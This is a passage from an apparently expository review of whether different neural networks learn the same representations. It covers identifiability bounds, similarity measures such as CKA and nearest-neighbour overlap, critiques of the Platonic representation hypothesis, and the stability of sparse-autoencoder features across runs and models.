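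Something similar happened in networks that Nielsen and colleagues trained to classify photographs. The cluster for trucks lay between those for cars and ships in one network, and between those for cars and horses in another. The two networks had nearly the same test loss, but the mean canonical correlation between their representations was only 0.55. Their predictions also differed, with a KL divergence of about 1.1, which is not small. The example therefore shows that equally good networks can have different representations, but not that networks with nearly identical predictions do in practice. The representations also had only two dimensions, which left little room for each cluster to be near every class it resembles.

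One remedy is to compare the two models' predictions with a distance that gives unlikely answers enough weight. Nielsen and colleagues define one based on how the models' log probabilities vary across inputs and answers. If this distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity of the representations, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of dimensions. This guarantee is hard to use in large models. With the 768 dimensions of the smallest GPT-2, it gives no information unless ε is below 0.00065. Even the small photograph classifiers had predictions too far apart for the bound to be informative.

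A simpler measure, from Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, compares the scores that enter the softmax, known as logits. They adjust each model's scores to average zero for every input, then take the mean squared difference, d². The mean canonical correlation is at least

1 − d² / (Mμ),

where μ is the variance of one model's scores in the least variable of the M directions they use. If d² is small compared with μ, the representations must be nearly linear functions of each other.

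If both models give every answer a probability of at least τ, then d² is at most 4(ln τ)²/τ times the KL divergence. With 50,000 answers, τ can't exceed 1 in 50,000, so this factor is at least 23 million. The bound is then useless unless the predictions are almost identical.

The choice of measure also mattered when Nielsen and colleagues trained "student" networks to imitate a "teacher". In a synthetic task, students that minimised the KL divergence and students that matched the logits were both right 99.9 per cent of the time, but their mean canonical correlations with the teacher were 0.58 and 0.999 respectively. In a set of bird pictures, a weighted sum of the representation could identify features such as crest colour in students that matched logits, but did scarcely better than guessing in those that minimised KL divergence. However, in both tasks the students that matched logits also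 ended with a lower KL divergence from the teacher, so part of their advantage may have come from easier training.

### Training that favours one solution

Even when the objective allows many representations, the training method may consistently produce the same one. In *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, Ziyin and Chuang (2025) prove such a result for deep linear networks, which multiply their input by one matrix after another.

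Suppose a two-layer network should multiply each of two inputs by 4. Alice's network doubles both inputs in its first layer and doubles them again in its second. Bob's first layer leaves x1 unchanged and multiplies x2 by 4, and his second layer multiplies x1 by 4 and leaves x2 unchanged. Both networks give the correct output, but Alice's hidden code is (2x1, 2x2) and Bob's is (x1, 4x2). No rotation or overall change of scale turns one code into the other. Almost all perfect solutions differ from one another in this way.

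Networks usually learn by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the weights in small steps using a few examples at a time. Because the steps are not infinitely small, SGD behaves approximately as if it also penalised large gradients. It therefore tends to avoid settings of the weights where a small change would greatly affect the error on individual examples. If the inputs and the noise in the targets are equally spread in both directions, this penalty is proportional to the sum of the squared weights. That sum is 16 for Alice and 34 for Bob, and no correct solution has a sum below 16.

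Ziyin and Chuang show that the penalty has the same effect in deeper networks, even if the networks differ in depth and width and receive their inputs in different units. At the lowest penalty, every layer of one network matches every layer of the other, up to a rotation and an overall scale. Each layer only has to be wide enough to carry out the task. According to *Neural Thermodynamics* (2025), which contains the original theorem, the result doesn't depend on the networks' initial weights. The layers match because SGD favours one kind of solution among those that compute the same function, not because of a bandwidth limit or the risk of losing an input.

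Ordinary training can easily upset this agreement. Weight decay, a common method that penalises large weights directly, would also choose Alice's solution in the example. But suppose Bob receives x2 in units that make it 100 times larger. Weight decay would then give him the hidden code (2x1, 20x2), while the SGD penalty would still give both inputs equal weight. Ziyin and Chuang list five more ways to break the match:

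- taking infinitely small steps, which leaves the result dependent on the initial weights;
- transforming the targets instead of the inputs;
- stopping at a solution that isn't the best one;
- giving one network relevant features that the other never sees;
- having a preferred solution so sensitive to changes in the weights that SGD can't settle there.

The theorem describes the solution with the lowest penalty but doesn't prove that SGD reaches it. The perfect match between layers is also less impressive than it sounds, because the middle layers of these networks do little except rotate their input. Ziyin and Chuang consider extending the result to nonlinear networks an important next step.

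### The guarantees compared

The mediator theorem holds whatever form two learners store their latents in, but the function that links one learner's latents to the other's may be too complicated to find. Identifiability results give much simpler links, but they place stricter requirements on how the learners are built or trained.

| Result | What the learners must share | What follows | If the conditions hold only nearly |
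|---|---|---|---|
| Mediator theorem (Wentworth and Lorell) | Predictions about the same two observables; one learner's latent is natural and the other's mediates | The other learner's latent determines the natural one | Uncertainty is at most the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error |
| Paired Gaussian inputs (*When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*) | The same latents and the same matching objective | Codes differ by a rotation or reflection | Error is roughly proportional to the excess loss |
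| Softmax models (Roeder and colleagues) | Identical probabilities, the same answers and the same number of dimensions | Last layers differ by a linear map | A small KL divergence guarantees little; a small logit distance is enough |
| Earlier layers (Nelson and colleagues) | Identical outputs, and later layers that barely distort distances | Layers nearly match after a rotation, reflection or shift | Error grows with the square root of a small distortion |
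| Concepts from classes (Zheng and colleagues) | The same class labels, a perfect fit and sparse links | Individual concepts match, apart from order and scale | Some concepts may stay mixed; no bound for an imperfect fit |
| Deep linear networks (Ziyin and Chuang) | The same targets, linearly related inputs and the lowest gradient penalty | All layers match, up to rotation and scale | The match can fail, for example with weight decay; no general bound |

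## How similar the representations of trained models are

Trained networks seldom meet the conditions of these guarantees exactly, so researchers also measure how similar their representations are. They give two networks the same inputs and compare the activations. They can't compare them unit by unit, because one network may represent an input by 768 numbers and another by 4,096, and even networks of equal width may use their units for different things. So they usually compare how each network relates the inputs to one another. Such comparisons have found real agreement between very different networks, but researchers dispute its extent, its cause and whether it grows with model size.

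### Comparing networks of different widths

**Centred kernel alignment (CKA)** compares two tables of similarities. For each network, we subtract the average activation and then compute the inner product of the activations for every pair of inputs. With n inputs, this gives an n × n table K, whatever the network's width. The score is

CKA = (sum of K1 × K2 over all entries) / (√(sum of K1²) × √(sum of K2²)),

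which is 1 if one table is a multiple of the other.

In the running example, S, A and B have eight equally likely combinations. Suppose we write each digit as +1 or −1, and that Alice's network stores (S, A) and Bob's stores (S, B). In Alice's table, the entry for a pair of inputs is 2 if they match in both S and A, −2 if they match in neither, and 0 otherwise. Bob's table uses the same rule with B in place of A. The products K1 × K2 add up to 64, and each table's squares add up to 128, so the CKA is 64/128 = 0.5. A third network that stored only S would have a CKA of 0.71 with either of them.

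**Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap** depends only on which inputs are close together. For each input, we list the k other inputs with the nearest activations in each network. The overlap is the average fraction of the list that the two networks share. Suppose one network places a robin, a sparrow, a bus and a lorry at 0, 1, 5 and 6 on a line, and another places them at 0, 1, 6 and 3. With k = 1, the robin, the sparrow and the bus each have the same nearest neighbour in both networks. But the lorry's nearest neighbour is the bus in the first network and the sparrow in the second, so the overlap is 3/4. Moving both vehicles 100 units further from the birds in the first network would not change this score.

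Neither score is zero for unrelated networks. If we match the inputs of one network with those of the other at random, the expected overlap is k/(n − 1), or 1/3 for the birds and vehicles. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives the corresponding value for CKA as √(d1 × d2)/(n − 1), where d1 and d2 are the networks' effective dimensions, roughly the number of directions in which their activations vary substantially. Alice's and Bob's codes each have an effective dimension of 2, so their chance level over eight inputs is 2/7, or 0.29. Two networks with effective dimensions of 256 would have a CKA of about 0.25 by chance even with 1,024 inputs.

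### The Platonic representation hypothesis

The best-known claim of convergence is the Platonic representation hypothesis. Huh and colleagues (2024) propose that as neural networks become more capable, they converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if they differ in architecture, objective and kind of data. They treat a photograph and its caption as partial views of the same events, and so expect networks that learn enough from either kind of data to recover the same structure.

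Huh and colleagues' main experiment used 1,024 images from Wikipedia and their captions. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) later repeated it in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. Huh and colleagues gave the images to image networks and the captions to language models. For each pair of networks, they compared every layer of one with every layer of the other by how many of each input's ten nearest neighbours the two layers shared, and kept the highest score. More capable language models shared more neighbours with the image networks. However, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) point out in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* that Huh and colleagues found only "a very weak trend of alignment between models" with CKA.

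Huh and colleagues suggested that many tasks, large capacity and a preference for simplicity all lead networks to form more similar representations. López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) explain in *Brain-Language Model Alignment* that each additional task rules out some representations, so fewer remain for a network that must solve many tasks. The same reasoning answered the laziness objection to the minimality argument.

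The preference for simplicity is closest to the minimality argument. Deep networks tend towards simple solutions, and Huh and colleagues expect this tendency to be stronger in larger networks. A simple solution may leave out private detail, but simplicity isn't the same as compression. A network that passes its input through unchanged, for example, performs a very simple computation but discards nothing.

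The two accounts seem to conflict about the effect of capacity. Huh and colleagues expect larger networks to have more similar representations, because they are more likely to reach the same good solution, while the minimality argument implies that representations should be similar when capacity is limited. Both could be right if a network needs a lot of capacity to compute a compact code. That would fit the earlier finding that the larger OLMo2 models compressed more than the smallest one.

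If a photograph and its caption are two views of the same events, a network that receives only the photograph and one that receives only the caption can have in common only the information that both views contain. The maximality argument has the same restriction, although the risk of losing an input isn't among the proposed causes.

Huh and colleagues also described an idealised learner for which convergence would be exact. The inner product of its representations of x and y equals, up to a constant, their pointwise mutual information (PMI):

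PMI(x, y) = log2(P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y))).

In the running example, the PMI is 1 bit for any two reports that can occur together. Reports 00 and 01 have the same PMI with every value of X2, so the learner doesn't need to distinguish them to meet this objective. The idealised learner therefore needs to represent only S, the minimal summary.

Bangachev and colleagues doubt that real networks resemble this learner. PMI depends on the data, so it may differ between collections of photographs and texts. A representation with at most a few thousand dimensions can reproduce the PMI of billions of data points only if the PMI values have a very simple structure, and Bangachev and colleagues know of no evidence that they do. Some contrastive networks also learn a scaling factor, which changes the best solution. It also isn't clear why a language model, which has a different objective, should reproduce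 PMI.

### Correcting for chance

Larger networks are usually wider and deeper, and both properties can raise a similarity score even when the representations are no more similar. Width can raise the chance level of CKA. Depth gives more pairs of layers to compare, so the highest score among them is more likely to be high by chance.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues randomly shuffled which caption went with which image, applied the same shuffle to every layer, and recorded the highest score over all pairs of layers. Repeating this many times gave a threshold that unrelated networks would exceed only 5 per cent of the time. They then set any score below the threshold to zero and rescaled the rest, so that the threshold became 0 and a perfect score remained 1. For example, a raw score of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50 becomes (0.60 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.20. On random data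 with no shared signal, the raw CKA rose with width, but the calibrated score stayed at zero.

They applied this method to 204 pairs of image networks and language models. Chance was a serious concern for CKA because the widths ranged from about a fifth of the number of inputs to eight times that number. Calibration lowered CKA's correlation with the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for Procrustes distance, which measures the mismatch after the best rotation, fell from 0.89 to 0.39, while the correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85.

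Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks converge on which inputs are close together, but not on the overall geometry. They call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis. A version of CKA that gives weight only to nearby inputs showed no agreement after calibration, so the networks did not agree on distances even among close neighbours. Comparisons of video networks with language models gave similar results, though only the larger video networks shared more neighbours with better language models.

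The hypothesis is weaker than the Platonic one, because networks with identical geometry must also have identical neighbours. Some of the original trend in CKA also remains, with a correlation of 0.45. The language models in these comparisons all date from 2023 or earlier, so the trends may not hold for current systems.

### Whether calibration removes too much

Shi and colleagues argue that the calibration can remove or reverse a trend. The chance level of CKA varies between layers because their effective dimensions differ. When researchers calibrate the highest score over all layers, the layers with the highest chance level set the threshold, and these may not be the layers that match best.

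Suppose a small language model's highest CKA with an image network is 0.50, and the threshold is 0.10. Its calibrated score is 0.40/0.90, or 0.44. A larger model's highest CKA is 0.60, but another of its layers has so many effective dimensions that the threshold is 0.40. Its calibrated score is 0.20/0.60, or 0.33, so it appears less similar to the image network than the small one does. If we calibrated only the best-matching layers, and their own threshold were 0.10, the larger model would score 0.56. Nearest-neighbour overlap can't produce this reversal, because its chance level is the same for every layer.

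Shi and colleagues tested the explanation on four families of language models. The table gives the rank correlation between a model's size and its highest CKA with an image network, averaged over 17 image networks.

| Family | Range of sizes (parameters) | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.56 to 7.1 billion | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 7 to 30 billion | 0.68 | −0.85 |
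| OpenLLaMA | 3 to 13 billion | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.07 to 6.9 billion | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend remained in Pythia, where the raw score grew faster than the threshold, but disappeared or reversed in the families where the score did not outpace the threshold. When Shi and colleagues instead calibrated CKA at a fixed layer, either the middle or the last, the trend kept its sign in all four families. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

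This is a good reason not to treat the calibrated maximum as decisive, but it doesn't strengthen the case for global convergence. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA have only three sizes each, too few for a statistically significant trend. In LLaMA-1, calibrating each pair of layers before taking the maximum also reversed the trend, although Shi and colleagues had predicted that it would not. So applying one layer's chance level to another can't be the only cause of the reversal in LLaMA-1.

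Huh and colleagues clipped extreme activations before scaling each representation to unit length, and this earlier step affected the results even more. With clipping, the BLOOMZ trends halfway through the network were 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for nearest-neighbour overlap, after subtracting chance. Without it, they were −1.00 and −0.92, so even the direction of the neighbourhood trend depends on clipping in this family. Clipping may still be sensible if a few huge activations would otherwise dominate every distance.

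### Which relations agree, and at what scale

CKA differs from nearest-neighbour overlap in two ways. It uses all pairs of inputs instead of only close ones, and it uses the sizes of their similarities as well as their order. In September 2026, You, Jang and colleagues tried to separate these differences in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* They chose to measure the overlap between minimum spanning trees because it covers the whole set of inputs but doesn't depend on exact distances. A minimum spanning tree is the shortest set of lines that connects all the points.

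In the earlier example, the trees for both networks join the robin to the sparrow and the bus to the lorry. The third line joins the sparrow to the bus in the first network and to the lorry in the second, so the trees share two of their three lines.

Tree overlap exceeded chance in all of the same 204 pairs of models and generally rose with model size, even after calibration. You and colleagues then gave each shared neighbour or line less weight when the two networks disagreed about its length. A 10 per cent difference in length reduced the weight to 0.91 at their mildest setting and to 0.39 at a stricter one. Both the neighbour and tree scores fell to about 85 per cent of their original values at the mildest setting and to about 35 to 40 per cent at the stricter one. Stricter weighting must lower the scores, so it is more informative that their rise with model size also became weaker. You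 and colleagues conclude that networks converge on relations at both local and global scales, but much less on distances.

The evidence for the global part is weak. Shi and colleagues point out that a minimum spanning tree always contains the line from each point to its nearest neighbour. Both shared lines in the example are nearest-neighbour lines, and the only line connecting the birds to the vehicles differs between the networks. In the trained models, about 88 per cent of the shared lines were nearest-neighbour lines, so tree overlap mostly measures the same thing as nearest-neighbour overlap with k = 1. The remaining lines matched more often than chance for nearly all pairs, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that this agreement rises with model size.

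They also tested whether image and language models put the distances in the same order and differ only in how they stretch them. If so, some increasing function should turn one model's distances into the other's. After a straight-line fit, the best increasing function explained only about a thousandth more of the mismatch. The models therefore differ in which distances are larger, as well as by how much.

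Nearest-neighbour overlap depends on how many images are compared. The ten nearest neighbours are the closest 4 per cent of a set of 256 images but the closest 0.06 per cent of a set of 16,384, so in the larger set two networks must agree on much finer distinctions. When Shi and colleagues enlarged a set of photographs by this amount, the median overlap between image and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085, but rose from about twice the chance level to 14 times. Overlap between different image models fell more slowly, and overlap between copies of one language model trained from different starting points hardly changed. When the number of neighbours counted grew in proportion to the number of photographs, the scores stayed nearly constant.

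### Agreement before training

To know whether learning causes agreement, we need to compare trained networks with untrained ones. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, gave 800 reasoning problems to 14 language models from eight families, ranging from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The trained models had an average CKA of 0.612 with one another, compared with 0.864 for versions with random weights.

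Chance could explain some of the higher figure, since these models have wide layers and saw only 800 inputs, but it can't explain the nearest-neighbour result. With k = 5, the overlap was 0.592 for the untrained models and 0.435 for the trained ones, while the chance level is 5/799, or 0.006. Similar texts can produce similar activations even in a network with random weights, because it still computes a function of its input. Much of the agreement could therefore come from the texts and the shared architecture.

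Usama and Chang conclude that models start out similar and that training makes them less so. But agreement between trained models depends greatly on which layers are compared. It averaged 0.944 in the middle layers. In a separate comparison, it was 0.875 before the layer where correct answers first became detectable and 0.274 after it. Usama and Chang's main text doesn't specify which layers produced the figure of 0.612, and choosing different layers might reverse the result.

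Networks can also learn the same concepts while becoming less similar overall. Two networks that pass the input through unchanged have identical representations before they learn anything. If each then learns the same useful variable but keeps different details, their similarity score falls, even though both now represent that variable explicitly. The untrained baseline therefore undermines raw scores as evidence of learned concepts, but it doesn't show that networks fail to learn the same ones.

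Usama and Chang also found that the models' representations weren't always more similar on problems that more of the models solved. CKA was 0.897 on problems that at most four of the 14 models solved, and 0.830 on those that at least ten solved. Nearest-neighbour overlap was also higher on the harder problems. Mathematics was the exception, with 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. If better knowledge of reality were the main source of agreement, we would expect more agreement on easy problems in other areas too.

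### Shared attributes in the data

Bangachev and colleagues trace the agreement to a simple structure in the data. In their model, each object has a small number of attributes, such as being striped or having wheels, and a network represents the object by adding up one direction for each attribute. The attributes depend only on the object, but networks differ in the directions they use, the weight they give to each attribute, and the noise left over from limited training.

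If the directions are nearly at right angles and the noise is small, two objects have similar representations when they share many attributes. Networks should then largely agree on which objects are close, even though their different weights change the distances. Gröger and colleagues reported this pattern.

To test the model, Bangachev and colleagues took 30 representations from text, image and multimodal networks and trained a **sparse autoencoder** on each, which is a network that learns a large set of directions and reconstructs each representation from only a few of them. In most pairs, the sparse codes had a higher nearest-neighbour overlap than the original representations, especially when one came from images and the other from text. Most of the exceptions were pairs of networks with the same kind of data. Bangachev and colleagues removed directions that were active very often or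 very rarely, so the higher overlap may be partly due to this filtering.

A second test concerned noise. Networks are trained on more examples of common words than rare ones, so their representations of common words should be more accurate and hence more alike. Across groups of 500 English words, agreement between language models and text-embedding models fell as words became rarer. The fall was roughly proportional to 1/√f, where f is the word's frequency, as errors from limited samples usually are. The fall remained when Bangachev and colleagues compared only words of the same grammatical type, or only words that every model treats as a single token.

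On this account, better models may agree more partly because they have trained on more data, so their representations contain less noise. The account also suggests that greater width can increase real similarity, because more dimensions allow the attribute directions to be closer to right angles. Correcting for width might remove some of this real similarity along with the similarity expected by chance. However, the evidence is correlational, and the models had at most 4 billion parameters.

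An attribute that one can recognise from both a photograph and its caption is a redund over the two, so this account is closer to the maximality argument than to the minimality argument. But Bangachev and colleagues did not measure how well each attribute can be recovered from either source.

### World models and brains

A world model is a network that predicts how its surroundings will change after an action. In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested whether learning to predict the same environment makes world models more alike. They trained world models with the same architecture in five simulated environments, including a maze and an object-pushing task. Each world model received its images through a different pretrained network, which stayed fixed.

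Each predictor was compared with one reference predictor by nearest-neighbour overlap. The predictors that used the transformer networks SigLIP and MAE became more like the reference in most environments. After one pass through the data, overlap between the predictors was usually lower than overlap between their fixed image networks, but it had often risen by the tenth pass. The predictors did not generally become more like their own image networks over this period. Some of the agreement therefore seems to come from training on the shared prediction task, not just from similarity between the image networks.

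The representations of the predictor that used ResNet, a convolutional network, stayed far from those of the others. Li and colleagues attribute this to the difference in architecture. But this predictor was by far the worst at two of the tasks, with success rates of 0.26 and 0.30 compared with the reference's 0.90 on both, so it may not have learned enough about those environments to converge with the others. Agreement didn't keep rising steadily with longer training.

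Brains are a more independent test, because they differ from artificial networks in structure and learning. López-Cardona and colleagues reviewed 25 studies that compared language models with brain activity recorded with functional magnetic resonance imaging while people read, listened or watched. In 22 of them, researchers trained a linear map from a model's activations to the brain's responses and scored the model by the correlation between predicted and actual responses.

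Several studies found that larger models predict the brain better, and one found that performance rises with the logarithm of model size. But a wider model also gives the linear map more inputs. Lin and colleagues controlled for this by comparing trained models with untrained ones of the same width and architecture, which, according to the review, reduced or even reversed the advantage of larger models. Hosseini and colleagues found that a model trained on 100 million words, a realistic amount for a child, predicted the brain nearly as well as models trained on billions.

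Evidence that more varied training helps is also mixed. One study found that training models to follow many kinds of instruction improved their scores by 6 per cent on average, while another found no significant benefit among models of the same size. López-Cardona and colleagues conclude that the studies support the Platonic hypothesis, but this seems too strong given the results with untrained controls. Some similarity between brains and language models does seem real, and Oota and colleagues found that specific linguistic properties contribute to it. But language models learn from text that people wrote, so brains and language models are not fully independent learners.

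### Which differences count

A claim that two representations are the same is incomplete until we specify which differences don't matter. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that this choice is part of the hypothesis, not a technical detail of the measurement. If we ignore only rotations, reflections and shifts, equivalent representations must have the same distances between points. If we also ignore overall scale, only the angles and the ratios of distances must match. If we allow any invertible linear map with a shift, even the angles can differ.

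Different similarity measures can give very different scores for the same two networks. Suppose both networks store (S, A) from the running example, but one makes S three times as large as A and the other makes A three times as large as S. Their CKA is 18/82, or 0.22, although each code is a linear function of the other. Canonical correlation analysis, which allows any invertible linear map, would give a perfect score of 1.

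A network's architecture also limits the choice. In a transformer, the influence of one position in a text on another depends on the inner product of two lists of numbers, called a query and a key. Multiplying every query by an invertible matrix and every key by the inverse of its transpose leaves these inner products unchanged, so the network computes the same function. But the angles between queries can change, so a finding about those angles would describe one way of writing down the network rather than the function it computes.

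For models that predict with a softmax, identical predictions determine the last layer only up to a linear map, so they don't guarantee a high CKA. Shi and colleagues found a similar freedom in linear autoencoders, which compress their input into a code with one matrix and reconstruct it with another. The second matrix can compensate for any invertible change to the code, so the objective doesn't determine the code's geometry. With ordinary gradient descent, none of 500 pairs of runs reached a CKA of 0.99, even with unlimited data. With weight decay, a small change to the training method, pairs did so reliably from 4,096 examples.

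### Similarity scores and shared latents

These scores compare whole representations, while a natural latent may be only a small part of each. When Alice stores (S, A) and Bob stores (S, B), their CKA is 0.5. It rises to 81/82, or about 0.99, if both networks make the shared digit S three times as large, and falls to 1/82, or about 0.01, if they instead make their private digits three times as large. In all three cases, each code contains exactly S and one private digit, and S is the natural latent. Two networks can therefore share a natural latent and still score low, because the score reflects how much of the variation in their activations that latent accounts for.

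A high score doesn't require a natural latent either. Two networks that copy the same input will match perfectly, even if the parts of that input have nothing in common. This may be largely why the untrained language models agreed.

Comparisons between image and language models are more informative, because the two networks receive different observables. If they agree on which items are neighbours, the photograph and the caption each contain enough information to work out some of the same relations, which is part of what redundancy requires. But the shared variable could be very coarse. Suppose two models agreed only on how to sort 16,384 photographs into 14 equal categories, and each picked a photograph's ten nearest neighbours at random from its category. Their expected overlap would be 10/1,169, or 0.0086, almost exactly the median that Shi and colleagues measured. The real models probably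 share something less tidy than 14 equal categories, but the score alone can't rule out agreement this coarse.

These scores also don't test mediation. To test it, researchers would have to identify the shared variable, hold it fixed, and check whether the caption still helps to predict the photograph. A variable that only sorts pictures into 14 categories would fail, because even among pictures of vehicles, a caption that mentions a red bus makes red more likely in the photograph.

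## Whether individual concepts match across systems

The minimality and maximality arguments predict that particular variables recur in different learners. A similarity score for whole representations can't confirm or rule this out, so researchers have to pick out single concepts in each system and check whether they match. They need a tool to extract concepts from a neural network, so the result depends on the tool as well as on the networks.

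### Splitting a network's activity into features

Single units in a network often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers usually look for concepts with a sparse autoencoder, which rebuilds the activity at one layer from a few directions in a large dictionary. If h is the list of numbers at that layer, the autoencoder approximates it as

h ≈ b + z1e1 + z2e2 + … + zFeF,

where b is constant, each e is a learned direction, and each z is zero or positive. A direction and its activation z together make up a **feature**. The dictionary may hold 16,384 features, with only 64 active for any one word. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and uses no human labels, but many of the resulting features are easy to interpret. One might be active for percent signs, and another for adverbs such as "often".

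Two dictionaries list their features in arbitrary orders, so we need a rule for matching them. Each feature has one direction that detects it and another that it adds to the reconstruction. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) paired the features of two dictionaries one to one, once for each kind of direction, to make the average similarity between paired directions as high as possible. They called a feature shared only if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. A cosine of 0.7 allows an angle of about 46 degrees, but it is far above chance. In 768 dimensions, the best match among 32,768 random directions would have a cosine of only about 0.15.

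### One network, different dictionaries

Paulo and Belrose trained two dictionaries on the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model, using the same text in the same order. Only the random starting weights differed, yet the dictionaries shared only 42 per cent of their 32,768 features. Dictionaries of about 131,000 features for a larger model, Llama 3 8B, shared 30 per cent. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35 per cent of the features in each had no match in any of the other eight.

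Some of the unmatched features were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Its assigned partner, with a cosine similarity of 0.10, responded to characters embedded in longer words. Both dictionaries come from the same network, so a difference between networks can't explain the mismatch.

Earlier work had found more agreement. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reports that training was robust across two seeds, the numbers that set a run's random choices. Paulo and Belrose point out that such studies used smaller dictionaries and a different way of keeping most features inactive. In their tests, agreement fell with dictionary size and rose with training time.

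Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each feature reappeared in other runs. They counted a feature as present in another run if any feature there had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with it. On average, a feature reappeared in about three quarters of the other runs. The table compares three kinds of autoencoder with similar numbers of active features.

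| How the autoencoder limits active features | Active at once | Variation in activity explained | Features in at least 95% of runs | Features in at most 5% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on total activation | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| Learned threshold for each feature | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| Fixed number of active features | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

Switching tools on the same network therefore raises the share of stable features from about half to four fifths. The more stable dictionaries also reconstruct the network's activity less accurately, so stability alone is a poor reason to prefer one.

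The unstable features matter less to the network. Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing them from the reconstruction worsened GPT-2's predictions less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. Automatic descriptions of unstable features mentioned substrings 39 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for stable features. The stable features more often concerned phrases and grammatical roles.

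Many of the unstable features may also be different descriptions of the same variable. Suppose a network represents the time of day as a point on a circle. One dictionary might describe the circle with three directions, pointing at midnight, 8 a.m. and 4 p.m., and another with directions pointing at 4 a.m., noon and 8 p.m. Either set can reproduce every time of day, and each dictionary's activations determine the other's. But each direction is 60 degrees from its nearest counterparts, a cosine of 0.5, so no feature would count as shared.

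Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2. The unstable features occupied fewer dimensions than the stable ones, and the main directions that summarised one run's unstable features also summarised another run's well. This evidence supports the explanation, but they acknowledge that it doesn't prove the explanation covers every unstable feature.

They also trained dictionaries on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. Hardly any of those features were stable, although automatic descriptions of them could still score well. Untrained language models can have very similar representations overall, as the previous section described, so stable features are better evidence than overall similarity that training has produced something definite, but they don't show that another network would learn the same things.

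### Features in different networks

We can compare features between two networks by when they are active, but not by their directions, because the networks' activations have different coordinates. In *Towards Universality* (2024), researchers trained dictionaries of 24,576 features on each layer of Pythia and of Mamba, a language model with a different architecture. For each Pythia feature, they found the Mamba feature whose activation correlated with it most strongly over a million tokens of web text. Gerasimov and colleagues cite this work as identifying corresponding features in the two architectures.

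Two features can correlate highly just because they respond to the same word in the input, as when each network has a feature for the word "lion". Features that respond to many different words with a common meaning are the best evidence of shared concepts. A match can also be partial. Suppose one network has a feature for lions and the other has one for lions and tigers, and each animal accounts for 1 per cent of the text. The correlation is about 0.70, so a loose threshold would count two different concepts as one.

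We can't tell how much of a mismatch comes from the networks without knowing how often two dictionaries for the same network disagree. If dictionaries for two networks matched on 35 per cent of their features, and two dictionaries for one of those networks matched on 42 per cent, most of the mismatch would occur even within a single network.

Researchers can avoid matching by training one dictionary jointly on several networks, with a single list of activations that has to reconstruct the activity of every network. But then the training itself produces some of the agreement. According to Paulo and Belrose, Marks and colleagues (2024) improved dictionaries for a single network by training two together and forcing them to align. With different networks, we would have to check how much less accurately the joint dictionary reconstructs their activity than separate dictionaries of the same size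 do. A small loss would mean that the same variables can describe all the networks, though other variables might describe each network equally well.

### Tasks with a known latent

When experimenters build the data, they know which variables a learner ought to find. Gerasimov and colleagues created artificial activity in 32 dimensions by adding together eight features at a time from a list of 100. Eighty of the features pointed in general directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. Autoencoders trained from different seeds found the same 80 features almost every time. The features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the runs broadly agreed on where the plane was.

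Some prediction tasks also have a known latent. Suppose a lamp behind a screen is red or green and changes colour with a probability of 10 per cent each minute. Once a minute, a sensor reports the colour and is right 90 per cent of the time. This is a hidden Markov process, because the reports depend on a state that the learner never sees. Let b be the probability that the lamp is red now, given all the reports so far. The next report will be red with probability

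0.18 + 0.64b,

so any network that predicts it perfectly must determine b.

But b is not an exact natural latent between the past and future reports. It mediates between them, but the future reports don't determine its exact value. Learners that predict in the same direction should agree with each other, so networks that predict forwards should agree on b, while a network that predicts backwards would need a different number.

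Modular addition shows how two networks can compute the same variable in forms that look unrelated. Adding modulo 7 is like working out which day of the week falls a given number of days after another. One network could place the seven days in order around a circle, so that moving forward a day is one seventh of a full turn. Another could use two sevenths of a turn for each day. Both codes determine the day and turn addition into rotation. Yet over all seven days, the coordinates of one circle are uncorrelated with those of the other, so canonical correlation analysis would give a score of zero.

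The sum isn't a natural latent of the two numbers either, because one number alone gives no information about it if all values are equally likely. The light on the staircase is the same case with addition modulo 2. So neither kind of task tests the minimality and maximality arguments well. A better test would train separate networks on data like the two reports in the running example, where S is a known natural latent, and check whether they all represent S in a simple form.

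### Translation without paired examples

Concepts can also be compared by their arrangement, instead of by matching features one by one. If two networks share the same arrangement, and it is irregular enough, it may be possible to translate between them without any examples of matching concepts. Suppose one network places a robin, a sparrow, a bus and a lorry at 0, 1, 5 and 7 on a line, and another network uses the same distances but a different starting point and direction. The two closest items must be the birds, and the remaining distances then identify all four items. If the lorry were at 6 instead, the arrangement would be symmetrical, and we couldn't tell the birds from the vehicles.

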